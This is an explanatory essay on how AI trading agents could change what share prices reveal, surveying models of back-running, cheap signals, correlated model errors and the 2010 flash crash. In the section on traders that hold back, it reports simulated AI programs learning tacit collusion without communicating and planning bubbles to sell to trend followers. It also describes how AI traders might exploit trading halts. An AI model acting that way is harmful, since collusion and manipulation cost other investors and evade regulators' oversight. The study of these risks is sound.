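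Yang and Zhu estimated that back-runners in US shares could earn between $2.5 billion and $15 billion a year, compared with about $37.5 billion for the institutions that do the research. These figures come from putting plausible numbers into a very simplified model, with small investors treated as the noise traders, so they give an order of magnitude at best.

### Faster traders and narrower spreads

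High-frequency traders can also intercept a single large purchase while it is under way. Many US stocks trade at more than 30 venues, and an investor who wants more shares than any one venue offers has to send orders to several at once. Because of small random delays, these orders don't all arrive together. *High-Frequency Trading and Market Performance* (Baldauf and Mollner, 2020) models what happens when other traders are fast enough to react between the first arrival and the last.

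In their model, a market maker posts prices at every exchange. Informed investors trade larger quantities than people who trade for other reasons, so when the market maker sees the first trade, it may cancel its offers at the other exchanges. Other fast traders, called snipers, wait for at least two trades and then try to buy at the old price before the investor's remaining orders arrive. Whether the market maker cancels or a sniper buys first, the investor may get fewer shares at the old price. Faster reactions therefore make research less profitable, and investors do less of it.

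Faster reactions also narrow the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which a market maker will buy and sell. This happens partly because the market maker loses less to informed traders when it can cancel its quotes in time, and partly because less research leaves fewer informed traders. A narrow spread is good for anyone who has to trade, but it can partly result from lost research, so studies that use only spreads to measure market quality would count some of the damage as a benefit.

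Baldauf and Mollner accept that markets must trade off narrow spreads against research. They show that sniping makes this trade-off worse than necessary, because the best combinations of spreads and research are possible only when all the profit from informed trading goes to those who produced the information. Exchanges could prevent sniping by briefly delaying every order except cancellations, which would let the market maker withdraw an outdated price before a sniper could use it. They could also collect orders and execute them together in frequent auctions. Neither change would stop a back-runner who studies orders over several days.

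### What AI agents could add

Pattern recognition may not have the same limits as speed. The finance scholar Larry Harris, whom Yang and Zhu quote, said in 2013 that anticipating orders depends less on fast communications than on "high-quality pattern-recognition algorithms". Learned models are good at recognizing patterns, so an AI trading agent could compare an unusual run of orders with a fund's past behaviour, recent company filings and news about suppliers, and judge who is buying and why. It could do this for thousands of companies, including small ones that no human trader would bother to watch.

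Market makers could use the same ability. Suppose, in the one-period model, that an AI system lets the market maker recognize orders that make up three quarters of the variance of noise trading. The standard deviation of the remaining noise is half what it was, so the informed trader's profit falls from $5,000 to $2,500. Some trading firms already know which orders are probably noise, because they pay retail brokers to send them small investors' orders.

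AI assistants could also reduce noise trading by talking households out of needless trades. Households unknowingly fund research through their losses on these trades, so researchers would earn less even though nobody was taking their profit. This doesn't make prices less informative in the 1980 model, but in Kyle's model it can end research on a company that only one investigator studies.

The size and even the direction of this effect are uncertain. The same assistants make trading easier, so some people may trade more. Many trades that look like noise come from people who need to save or spend, and good advice won't remove those trades.

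### How informed traders can respond

Investigators can use AI too, most obviously to hide their trading. An execution program can vary the size, timing and pace of its orders so that they look like ordinary trading. A study by Sağlam, which Yang and Zhu cite, found that large orders cost more to execute when the program splits them in a regular pattern, so investigators can gain by splitting them irregularly.

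However, the informed trader in the table above was already hiding her trades as well as possible and still lost about a quarter of her profit. Random selling followed by buying can also look like market manipulation to a regulator. Stiglitz pointed out that hiding orders costs money and leads trading firms to spend more on uncovering them, a contest he considered worse than zero-sum. If both sides buy better AI, both may spend more while the informed trader's share of the profit hardly changes.

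Informed traders can also move to dark pools, private venues that don't display orders before they are executed. Stiglitz expected researchers to move there for fear of being imitated. He counted this as a further loss because society gives up some of the transparency of public markets and dark pools may themselves be open to manipulation. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) studies a version of Kyle's model in which the market maker sees the order flow only through added noise. In that model, the market maker bears the cost of privacy. A real market maker would presumably try to recover the cost through fees or wider spreads, or stop trading at that venue.

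Imitation is also less damaging once the informed trader has bought what she wants. If a back-runner had identified the heat-pump analyst after she bought 10,000 of her 40,000 shares and pushed the price straight to $54, she would have made $37,500, less than the $60,000 her research cost. If she had stayed hidden until she owned about 17,000 shares, she would have covered that cost. From then on, imitators would only bring forward the price rise she was waiting for.

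That gives her a reason to buy more slowly and hold for longer. If noise orders are independent from week to week, their standard deviation over four weeks is twice that over one week. By the one-period formula, she could make up for a halving of noise trading by spreading her purchases over four weeks instead of one, as long as nobody else learned the same thing in the meantime. A second halving would require sixteen weeks, but the company was due to report in six, and then everyone would know about the orders. If she had discovered the faulty compressor seals instead, she could have waited sixteen weeks.

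## The view that AI changes which information prices carry

An AI agent could also take the heat-pump analyst's profit without watching her trading orders, because strong demand leaves public evidence. The compressor supplier advertises for night-shift workers, a ministry publishes the number of heating grants it has paid, and a copper-tube maker mentions rising orders in its annual report. A language model could put these together in minutes, and the share price might be $53 before she had booked her trip. The model could not learn about the seals that crack in frost this way, because nobody has written about them.

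On the third view, which information prices carry matters more than how informative they are overall. AI makes records much cheaper to analyse but barely lowers the cost of finding unrecorded facts. Prices could therefore become more informative overall while losing facts that their readers can't get anywhere else.

### Cheap signals that arrive first

Careful research takes time, so rough signals reach the market before accurate ones. Dugast and Foucault (2018), in *Data abundance and asset price informativeness*, found that cheaper rough signals can make prices less informative, because fewer traders then pay for the accurate ones.

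Dugast and Foucault's working paper (2017) sets out the model. A share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing. A raw signal comes first, such as a program's instant reading of a company filing. With probability *r* it reveals the share's value, and otherwise it is pure noise. A processed signal arrives later and reveals whether the raw one was genuine.

If the price is still $0.50 when the first buyer of the processed signal receives it, she earns $0.50 a share whenever the raw signal was genuine, or *r*/2 on average. If traders with the raw signal have already moved the price, she earns less when the signal was genuine, but she can also profit by trading against it when it was noise. Her average profit is then *r*(1 − *r*) a share. The early trades cut her average profit from 40 cents to 16 cents when *r* is 0.8, but raise it from 15 cents to 21 cents when *r* is 0.3.

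Traders who act in haste help a careful researcher only when their information is poor. In April 2013, a fake tweet about explosions at the White House sent US shares down for about three minutes, which gave anyone who had checked it a chance to buy cheaply. When Dugast and Foucault let sellers set the fees for both raw and processed signals, cheaper raw signals reduced demand for processed ones unless the reliability of the raw signals, *r*, was below a threshold somewhat under one half. Where demand fell, prices were more informative at first and less informative later. By this logic, the most damaging AI would read filings correctly most of the time but not always, because researchers would have little to earn even though many of its errors still needed correcting.

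Dugast and Foucault suggest that this might help explain a pattern in the data of Bai, Philippon and Savov, who found that prices became more informative for companies in the S&P 500 but less informative across all US shares. Bai, Philippon and Savov attributed the decline to changes in the kinds of companies that sell shares to the public.

The loss depends on the rough signal arriving first. In Dugast and Foucault's later model (*Equilibrium data mining and data abundance*, 2025), quantitative fund managers search through data for good predictors. More data can make them search less hard, yet prices always become more informative. *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* finds a trade-off similar to the earlier one in a model of analysts who forecast both near and distant earnings. When short-term data become cheaper, the analysts' short-term forecasts improve, but their long-term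 forecasts may get worse because they collect less information about the distant future.

### Studying companies or studying other traders

Investors can also study each other's demand for shares. Farboodi and Veldkamp (2019), in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology*, modelled investors who divide their computing power between data about companies' future dividends and data about demand. Demand data help an investor recognise trades that have nothing to do with a share's value. She can then trade against them, or subtract their effect from the price to infer what informed traders know.

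When computing is scarce, investors study companies. Almost all trades are uninformed, so there is little point in identifying which ones are. As computing becomes more plentiful, more trades reflect information, and demand data, which help investors identify uninformed trades, become valuable. For a while, demand data become more valuable as more people use them, because everyone who extracts information from the price also trades on it, which leaves more in the price for others to extract. In the long run, investors process both company data and demand data, in fixed proportions.

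A share's price next year will depend on what traders know then, which is one reason there is always more to analyze. If traders have more data next year, prices will react more strongly to news, which makes those prices harder to predict today.

In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, research on companies declines as investors shift to demand data, but when they fitted the model to financial data, prices still became steadily more informative. Demand data made the average trader better informed about companies, even though fewer traders were studying companies directly. They therefore treat price informativeness as a measure of total information, not of how much investors are finding out about companies. Their model leaves out trades made to disguise what a trader knows, like the random orders in Yang and Zhu's model of back-running, so it may understate how much those who do the research lose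 to imitation.

### Why better analysis weakens private signals

Farboodi and Veldkamp count both a factory visit and a clever reading of an annual report as data about a company. Shimao's model separates private information from the analysis of public information. All investors in the model have the same public record of past prices, dividends and economic statistics, and each also has a private signal. A more capable AI extracts more information from the public record without receiving any additional data.

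Suppose, as in the 1980 model, that a share pays θ + ε, where nobody can predict ε. After a trader has analysed the record and the price, her remaining uncertainty about θ has variance *u*. She also has a private signal, which is θ plus an error with variance *k*. Her best forecast gives the signal a weight of *u*/(*u* + *k*), so the better she can already predict θ, the less the signal changes her forecast.

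That alone doesn't settle how much she trades on the signal. Better analysis also makes the share less risky to hold, which encourages her to take larger positions. If *w* is the variance of ε, the variance of her forecast is *w* + *ku*/(*u* + *k*). With risk aversion *a*, a one-unit rise in her signal makes her buy this many more shares:

[*u*/(*u* + *k*)] / (*a* × [*w* + *ku*/(*u* + *k*)])

If *a*, *k* and *w* all equal 1 and a better AI cuts *u* from 1 to 1/4, the weight on the signal falls from 0.5 to 0.2 (60%), while the risk falls only from 1.5 to 1.2 (20%). She therefore buys an extra sixth of a share instead of an extra third. The weight always falls by a larger proportion than the risk because no analysis can remove ε. Without ε, the two effects would cancel.

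If every trader upgraded in this way, the effect of private signals on total orders would halve, while noise trading would stay the same. Shimao defines the precision of new information as the square of that effect divided by the variance of the noise. This precision measures how accurately someone who could repeat all the public analysis could infer θ from the price. In this example, it falls to a quarter.

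Shimao then calculated results for a fuller market model in which conditions change over time. In it, 55% of investors gain the ability to analyse three past periods as well as the latest statistics. The precision of new information falls from 2.47 to 2.26 when they first use the new system, and to 2.07 once all investors have retrained their forecasts on the new prices. Much of the second fall comes from the 45% who never upgrade. These investors have more accurate private signals than the others, but rely on them less when prices contain better analysis. If they alone had retrained, precision would have fallen to 1.99.

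### What is new in a price and what it shares

A price that contains less new information can still be more useful to some people. Imagine one observer who can do only basic analysis of the record, and another who can do everything that the advanced AI can. Shimao splits what the basic observer learns from the price *P* into two parts:

I(θ; *P* | basic analysis) = I(θ; *P* | advanced analysis) + shared analysis

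Here I(θ; *P* | …) is how much seeing the price reduces uncertainty about θ for somebody who has already done the analysis specified after the bar. The first term on the right is information that is new even to the advanced observer, including what traders have seen for themselves. The last term is what better-equipped traders concluded from the record and passed on through their trades. It can be negative, because advanced analysis sometimes helps an observer interpret the price and so becomes more useful once she has seen it.

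In Shimao's calculated market, the two parts move in opposite directions:

| | Nobody has the advanced AI | 55% of investors have it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New information beyond advanced analysis | 0.178 | 0.154 | −13% |
| What a basic observer learns from the price | 0.357 | 0.484 | +36% |
| Basic observer's remaining uncertainty about θ | 0.207 | 0.160 | −22% |
| Advanced observer's remaining uncertainty about θ | 0.122 | 0.128 | +5% |
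| Benefit to a trader of upgrading | 0.0233 | 0.0102 | −56% |

After the change, a regulator with only basic tools is better informed, while one who already had the advanced AI is slightly worse informed. But if a regulator adopts the AI at the same time as the traders, her uncertainty falls by 38%, from 0.207 to 0.128. In this example, the loss of new information does only modest harm to anybody who keeps up with the technology.

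This reassurance depends partly on treating θ as a single number, which lets a good inference from records make up for a missing observation. A manager who needs to know about the compressor seals can't substitute that inference for an observation of the seals.

Shimao repeated the calculation for 180 versions of the market, varying noise, risk aversion and other features. Trading and retraining settled into an equilibrium in 147 of them. In all 147, the amount of new information fell, the basic observer learned more and the benefit of upgrading declined. The other 33 did not reach an equilibrium, so they are not evidence for or against the result.

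### Trained networks and real companies

In the calculated market, everyone's forecasts are assumed to fit the market perfectly. In Shimao's simulated markets, neural networks learned from limited data and retrained on the prices that their own trades had produced. As the larger network spread, seeing the price became 12.4% more useful for forecasting dividends to an observer with a small network, and 6.8% less useful to one with a large network. The benefit of upgrading fell from 0.0213 to 0.0119, the 44% decline mentioned earlier.

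These experiments started from only three sets of trained networks, though all three gave changes in the same direction. The large network had 4,260 adjustable parameters, far fewer than a language model has. None of the nine markets settled down in a longer series of twelve retraining rounds, so the results describe markets that were still adjusting. A separate test of the first step, the move to a larger model, gave less consistent results. On average, larger networks forecast better and passed on less new information, but in one of three training runs for each type of network they passed on more.

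Shimao used data from real companies to compare two statistical models that predicted quarterly earnings relative to analysts' earlier forecasts. One used a short public history, and the other used longer histories and looked for more complex patterns. Shimao then gave both models the share price, the company's market value and the latest monthly return. Across 58,807 company-quarters that neither model had trained on, this reduced squared error by 0.60% for the simpler model and 0.14% for the richer one. The difference supports the claim that weaker analysts learn more from prices, though both improvements are tiny. Because both models used the same historical prices, the test doesn't show whether AI trading changed the information in those prices.

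In the last test, Shimao gave two language models, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the same anonymous financial data for 50 company-quarters, along with a hypothetical private estimate of the next earnings surprise. Only the estimate was changed. When the data included past returns, the newer model's forecast moved about 6% less than the older one's. Without the returns, the gap was just over half as large. One would expect this if the newer model got more out of the public data and so relied less on the private estimate.

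Another result of the same test fits the theory less well. Both models responded more strongly to the private estimate when they had the returns, but the theory predicts that useful public information would make them respond less. The two models also differ in many ways besides their skill at analysis. They only made forecasts, so the test does not show how either would trade.

### Facts that the record cannot anticipate

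Shimao's proof that better analysis weakens private signals applies to a market at the moment the new AI first trades. It assumes the private signals concern the same thing the AI is learning to predict. Unlike the faulty seals, the analyst's news about orders fits this assumption, because public records contain hints of strong orders.

The effect can then reverse. Suppose the share's value depends on the seals, on national demand for heating and on something unpredictable, each with a variance of 1, and the analyst's information about the seals has an error variance of 1. If we ignore what she learns from the price, then without AI her forecast gives her information a weight of 0.5 and has a variance of 2.5, so with *a* = 1 she buys 0.2 extra shares for each unit of good news. Suppose an AI then removes three quarters of the uncertainty about national demand. The weight stays at 0.5 because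 the records contain nothing about the seals, but the variance falls to 1.75, so she buys 0.29 extra shares. Better analysis of records has led her to trade more on what she found, and more of it reaches the price.

Shimao acknowledges that the proof gives no general answer in such cases. The opposing effects still appeared in some experiments where payoffs depended on things outside the private signals, so the reversal is only a possibility. If it occurs, AI would mostly displace discoveries that duplicate what the record could have revealed. In Hirshleifer's terms, these would often be foreknowledge.

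The proof also requires each AI to use one fixed rule for how strongly to react to a private signal and how much risk to expect. In Shimao's counterexample, a better AI could tell ordinary economic announcements from unusually large ones and react differently after each. Its forecasts improved, and the average precision of new information rose by 42%. Real trading systems adjust their risk estimates all the time, so this exception could matter in practice.

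Shimao's third theorem shows all three changes happening together in equilibrium, but only in a simple market where a small share of investors have upgraded. The figures for wider adoption come from calculation and simulation. Every version of the model assumes that individual investors are too small to move prices and that the amount of noise trading is fixed.

### The reward for computing and the reward for a fact

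The benefit of an upgrade in Shimao's model measures only the value of better analysis of the record. Everyone in the model keeps receiving private signals for free and cannot choose to stop looking for facts, so the falling benefit is not evidence that research becomes unprofitable.

The formula for the value of an upgrade can still provide an estimate of what a fact is worth. It compares how uncertain a trader is about the payoff with and without the upgrade, and the same comparison works with and without a private signal. For an investor with one of the more accurate signals in the calculated market, the signal is worth:

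| Trader's own analysis of the record | Before others upgrade | After others upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.224 | 0.175 |
| Advanced | 0.129 | 0.137 |

A trader who keeps to basic analysis loses 22% of her signal's value when others upgrade, because she can now learn some of what it contains from the price. If she upgrades too, the signal's value falls from 0.224 to 0.137, a loss of 39%. The reward for finding a fact therefore also falls, at least when the record helps to predict that fact. If finding it cost 0.2, either trader would have paid before AI spread, but neither would pay afterwards.

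Among traders who already have the advanced AI, though, a private signal becomes slightly more valuable as others adopt the AI, because prices then reflect fewer private observations. This is a weak version of the self-correction in the 1980 model. The value of computing has no similar correction and keeps falling. For a trader with basic analysis, the signal is worth about ten times as much as upgrading to the advanced AI before others adopt it, and 17 times as much afterwards. These ratios depend on how accurate Shimao made the signals, but they suggest that a firm choosing between more computing and more factory visits could have a stronger case for the visits than before, even if both earn less.

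The value of computing may not fall to zero. *Equilibrium Information Aggregation under Machine Learning* (Ellis, Piccione and Zhang, 2026) studies traders who forecast with a Chow–Liu tree, a 1968 algorithm that simplifies data by keeping only the strongest links between pairs of variables. For a trader with one private signal, the variables are the share's value, its price and the signal, and the algorithm keeps two of the three links. If the price revealed almost everything about the value, the link between signal and value would be the weakest. The algorithm would drop it, all traders would ignore their signals, and the price would have no private information left to reveal. This limits how informative the price can be, however little noise there is.

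Ellis and colleagues infer that competition doesn't remove the advantage of sophisticated algorithms, and that traders always have some reason to gather information. That is compatible with Shimao's results, in which the benefit of upgrading roughly halves but stays above zero. But a Chow–Liu tree is far cruder than a current AI agent, and a better algorithm might keep all three links.

### When traders share an analyst

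So far each trader has used her own copy of the AI and kept her signal private. But many people will ask a chatbot that somebody else runs, and Kuhle (2024), in *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots*, points out that their questions can reveal what they know. An analyst who asks how a third shift at a compressor factory would affect a heat-pump maker's sales has told the chatbot's owner about the third shift. With questions from enough traders, the owner could work out θ and profit from facts that other people paid to find. The traders might still keep asking because the answers are useful to them.

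The answers can also make prices less accurate. In Kuhle's main model, traders with private signals all read the same report, which contains an error, and each misreads it slightly. The price would reveal θ exactly without the report, but the report's error influences everyone's orders and ends up in the price. Explaining the report more clearly makes the problem worse, because traders then rely on it more. If misreadings have the same variance as the errors in private signals, the price is four times as precise as the report. If a chatbot's explanation cut the variance of misreadings by three quarters, the price would be only about 1.6 times as precise as the report.

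## The view that correlated or unreadable AI trading is the greater danger

In Kuhle's model, a mistake in one report ends up in the price because every trader has read the report. AI agents could make the same mistake without reading the same report, because many of them run on the same few models, and agents that share a model or training data tend to make the same errors. This situation is called a monoculture, and it is one reason some economists worry more about AI making prices wrong in new ways than about AI making them too accurate. Agents might also learn to hold back what they know, abandon a market all at once, or set prices that people cannot interpret.

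### Shared errors

Suppose that *N* agents each forecast a share's value, that every forecast has an error with variance σ², and that any two errors have a correlation of *r*. Each error then has a part that all the agents share, with variance *r*σ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − *r*)σ². Averaging the forecasts divides the variance of the agents' own parts by *N* but leaves the shared part as it was. The average therefore has an error variance of

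σ² × (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

The average of *K* independent forecasts would have an error variance of σ²/*K*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that the agents are worth:

*K* = 1/(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

With 100 agents and a correlation *r* of 0.5, *K* is about 2. A million agents would barely raise it, because *K* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 in this case.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the correlation between AI forecasters' errors in a simulated betting market. Ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right about 68% of the time, no better than one copy alone, and increasing the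 number of copies to as many as 40 didn't help. Errors were less correlated between models from different families, averaging 0.40, so ten such models would be equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

Much of the similarity came from preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, although it also raised the share of correct answers from 68% to 78%. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, where shared mistakes are especially likely. The copies also had no private signals, so the market had little information to combine beyond what one model had learned in training.

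Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, ran a test closer to real trading. They gave seven models 64 descriptions of a market and recorded what each model would buy or sell. They removed the part of these orders explained by the gap between the share's price and its value, and compared what was left. They estimated that averaging over any number of models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, so *r* is about 0.5 and *K* about 2 here too.

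More capable models gave more similar answers, and it made no clear difference whether the same company had built both. Using several providers may therefore help less than one would hope. Noise could explain part of the pattern, because weaker models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlations. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers to each description, which removes only some of that noise.

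Agents that act alike can also make prices more accurate. Ross and colleagues ran simulated markets in which language models received a roughly correct estimate of a share's value. As the models replaced noise traders, the price followed the value more closely. They then added eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. In markets with only language models, the price was then on average five to seven times as far from the value as in markets with only noise traders. No trader in these markets could check the claim and trade against the others.

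Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applied similar reasoning to AI agents that manage household savings. In September 2026 one provider accounted for 80.5% of the world's chatbot use. Kohli combined such market shares with the correlation from Ross and colleagues, and assumed that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from the circumstances of individual clients. On these assumptions, the agents' views are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many millions of clients they serve. Splitting the clients among a very large number of equal providers would raise that number only to 3.5.

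In Kohli's simulations, the large market-wide falls came from automated risk rules, such as selling whenever volatility rises, which many agents followed at the same moment, rather than from this monoculture of views. Agents that share an opinion mostly sell one company's shares to buy another's, which misprices single companies but hardly moves the market. Moving from today's concentration of providers to ten equal ones made no difference to the market-wide falls. Varying the risk rules between clients, slowing trades and capping the agents' trading under stress together made the falls 63% smaller.

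Concentration did matter when one provider's model was fed false information. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the agents, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Kohli also replayed the 2020 crash with AI agents holding a tenth of the market, which deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. However, the simulated agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the simulation leaves out investors who would see the agents' selling as a chance to buy.

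### Traders that learn to hold back

Competition between informed traders helps bring information into prices. In the earlier example of Kyle's model, a share is worth $10 more than expected, and each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent. Suppose that two traders know this and the market maker's rule stays the same. If each places her best order given the other's, each buys 667 shares, the price rises by $6.67 on average, and each earns about $2,220. If they agreed to buy only 500 each, the price would rise by $5 and each would earn $2,500. But each would be tempted to cheat, because buying 750 while the other buys 500 earns about $2,810.

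People usually have to talk to one another to sustain such an agreement, and regulators look for evidence that they did. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found that trading programs can reach the same result without communicating. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of estimated profits for each action in each situation, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and updates that estimate based on the result. The programs traded repeatedly in an extended version of Kyle's model, and the only past data they were given were the previous round's price and value.

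When there was little noise, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near the level that caution produces. If it moved too far from that level, they all traded aggressively for a while and earned less, which made cheating unprofitable. This works only if the programs can infer each other's orders from the price. With a lot of noise, they can't tell a burst of noise trading from cheating, so the threat of aggressive trading doesn't deter cheating.

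Programs in very noisy markets still traded too little, because of a bias in how they learned. Suppose a program tries buying heavily on good news, and noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same round. The program pays too much, records a loss and rarely tries that action again, so the low estimate of the action's value stays in its table. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit, repeats the action and soon corrects its high estimate. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it gave the programs higher profits than competition would have. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that such extra profits appeared when noise was low or high but not in between.

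In both cases the market became less liquid and prices less informative. The price-trigger strategy also limits itself, because the programs need informative prices to monitor one another, and their cautious trading makes prices less informative.

Collusion among AI traders strengthens the incentive to do research, the opposite of what Stiglitz feared. Colluding traders reveal less of what they know and earn more from it, so information is worth more to anyone who can trade alongside them. The simulated programs got their information for free, so the results don't show whether the higher profits would pay for more research. If those profits attracted new informed traders, price-trigger collusion would weaken, since Dou and colleagues found that it is stronger when there are fewer informed traders. Collusion that depends on biased learning requires all the programs to be equally naive.

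Goldstein argues that such experiments are credible guides to real markets because algorithms, unlike people, can't tell a laboratory from the field. This answers one common objection to experiments, but not the objection that the rules of a simulated market stay fixed for as long as the programs need to learn them, while competitors and regulations in a real market keep changing.

Dou (2026), in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, describes programs that can also plan ahead. Their market contains trend followers, who buy because a price has risen, and arbitrageurs with limited means to trade against them. The programs are informed of the share's value, but when trend following is strong, they learn to push the price above it together, without communicating, and then sell to the trend followers. This is harder to coordinate than simple caution, because each program has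 a reason to abandon the plan once a bubble is large, and if no large bubble forms, the others cannot easily punish a program that abandoned it.

### Sudden withdrawal

Fast traders provide much of a market's liquidity, but they are seldom required to keep trading. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The crash briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value, Ross and colleagues note. The two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed it in a joint report later that year, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

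Prices were already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. As they passed contracts rapidly among themselves, volume rose, which made the fund's program sell faster.

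Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-Mini fell by more than 5%. In the last 14 seconds of that fall, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The exchange's safety system then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' systems had stopped automatically because prices were moving so much, and some firms withdrew altogether. Orders to sell at any price met penny bids that market makers had posted as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% higher or lower than a few minutes earlier.

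In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as E-Mini prices fell. They usually held small positions for very short periods, so they would not have absorbed a sale of this size. The same danger existed on ordinary days, when nobody needed them to hold much. None of these programs was an AI agent in the current sense, and the collapse didn't require them to agree on what shares were worth.

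Learning programs might leave a market for another reason. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, simulated investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. If too many withdraw, the fund may fail, so each investor must consider what the others will do. Q-learning investors all withdrew, even when the fund's finances were strong. Withdrawing always paid a little, but staying sometimes paid nothing, and each time that happened, the program lowered its estimate of what staying was worth. A similar bias raised the profits of the trading programs in Dou and colleagues' study, but here it left all the investors worse off.

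Investors run by language models never withdrew from a strong fund. Their behaviour was unpredictable when the fund was in a middling state, in which it would survive if investors stayed and fail if they all left. Identical models with identical instructions then formed different beliefs about what the others would do. This is a reason to be cautious about the correlation formula, because copies that make the same factual errors may still disagree when they have to guess each other's behaviour.

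Anand and colleagues also gave each language model its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's finances. The models' beliefs became more similar, and the models began to act alike. The Q-learning investors didn't respond to such estimates. At least in this game, private information helped language-model investors coordinate. That is a reason to want it in a market of AI agents, apart from its effect on prices.

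### Prices that readers cannot interpret

People could learn less from prices than they used to, even in a calm market. In August 2026, Brunnermeier argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that people can infer information from a price only if they understand how traders' information gets into it. If AI agents trade on representations of the world that no person can translate, people can't make that inference, even though the price contains the information.

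In Grossman and Stiglitz's 1980 model, uninformed traders infer θ from the price because they know exactly how informed traders turn θ into orders. Suppose a price normally rises by half the value of any good news, so a $2 rise suggests news worth $4. If uninformed traders know only that AI agents might move the price by anything from a quarter of the news's value to all of it, the same $2 rise could mean news worth anywhere from $2 to $8.

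Brunnermeier calls the underlying problem asymmetric understanding. AI agents have learned from a vast written record of how people think, while people may be unable to predict the agents. His example is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators took it for a mistake and only later saw why it was strong, so the asymmetry in that case was temporary.

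People don't always need to understand a mechanism to use it. As Brunnermeier himself points out, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it works. Likewise, an investor who can't follow the agents' reasoning could still measure how well past prices predicted later profits, and rely on that. But unlike aspirin, AI agents adapt to whoever trades with them or regulates them, so the argument depends on whether the relation between prices and outcomes lasts long enough to estimate. Estimating it is much easier for quarterly earnings than for profits five years ahead.

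Unreadable prices would hurt some people more than others. Investors in index funds rely on other people's research being visible in prices, and Brunnermeier expects this free-riding to become less attractive. Traders who have discovered something might even benefit, because imitators would learn less from the price, as they do when there is more noise. This protection would mainly help AI agents. Brunnermeier says the agents read people rather well, so an AI back-runner could still work out what a human analyst's orders mean. The clearest losers would be managers, regulators and others who use prices without trading.

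Brunnermeier presents all this as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and he thinks the advantages of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. He offers no measurements, but one could test part of the argument by checking whether, as AI trading spreads, forecasters who see prices lose their advantage over those who don't.

### Halts, separate markets and varied agents

To deal with sudden falls, regulators already have circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) considered whether AI trading needs something similar. She said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents respond in the same way to the same triggers, they could amplify volatility when markets are under stress.

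She raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown, but she did not commit the Bank to them. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of agents' design lead to herding.

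The five-second pause in 2010 is good evidence that a halt can help, at least against programs that don't anticipate it. Brunnermeier warns that AI traders could learn to exploit such a rule, either by triggering a halt to shut out rivals or by taking positions ahead of the auction that restarts trading. He doubts kill switches even more, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity and switching them off would remove it just when people need to trade.

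He would rather separate markets in advance, with a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade in the slow one, and using it in normal times would maintain their skills. With separate venues, however, liquidity would be lower every day. Keeping the venues apart would also take some care, because any trader with access to both could profit from a difference between their prices and so carry a disturbance from one to the other.

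Brunnermeier suggests countering collusion with frequent auctions at randomized times and less detailed public data, so that programs can't tell which of them stopped colluding. But less detailed data would also leave outsiders with less to learn from the market. He also proposes requiring diverse trading architectures. The experiments with fund investors support this proposal better than the studies of monoculture do, because Q-learning and language models behaved very differently in the experiments, while the studies found that language models from different companies often behaved alike. Kohli's simulations support varying the automated rules, which seems easier to require and check than varying a model's reasoning.

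### Whether herding rewards dissent

If AI agents make shared errors, somebody who doesn't share them should be able to profit. Adding one more agent of the same kind to the 100 whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the error variance of their average by 0.01%. Adding an equally accurate forecast with an independent error would reduce it by about a third, if the forecast were properly weighted. The same forecast would reduce the variance by only 1% if the 100 agents' errors were also independent, so monoculture makes independent research much more valuable.

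This view partly contradicts the fear of perfect arbitrage. A price can't be so accurate about a fact that research into it earns nothing and also be badly wrong about that fact, so the two problems can coexist only if they concern different facts. Prices might be nearly perfect on facts the agents read correctly and wrong on facts they all misread or never see. The profit from research would then move to the second kind.

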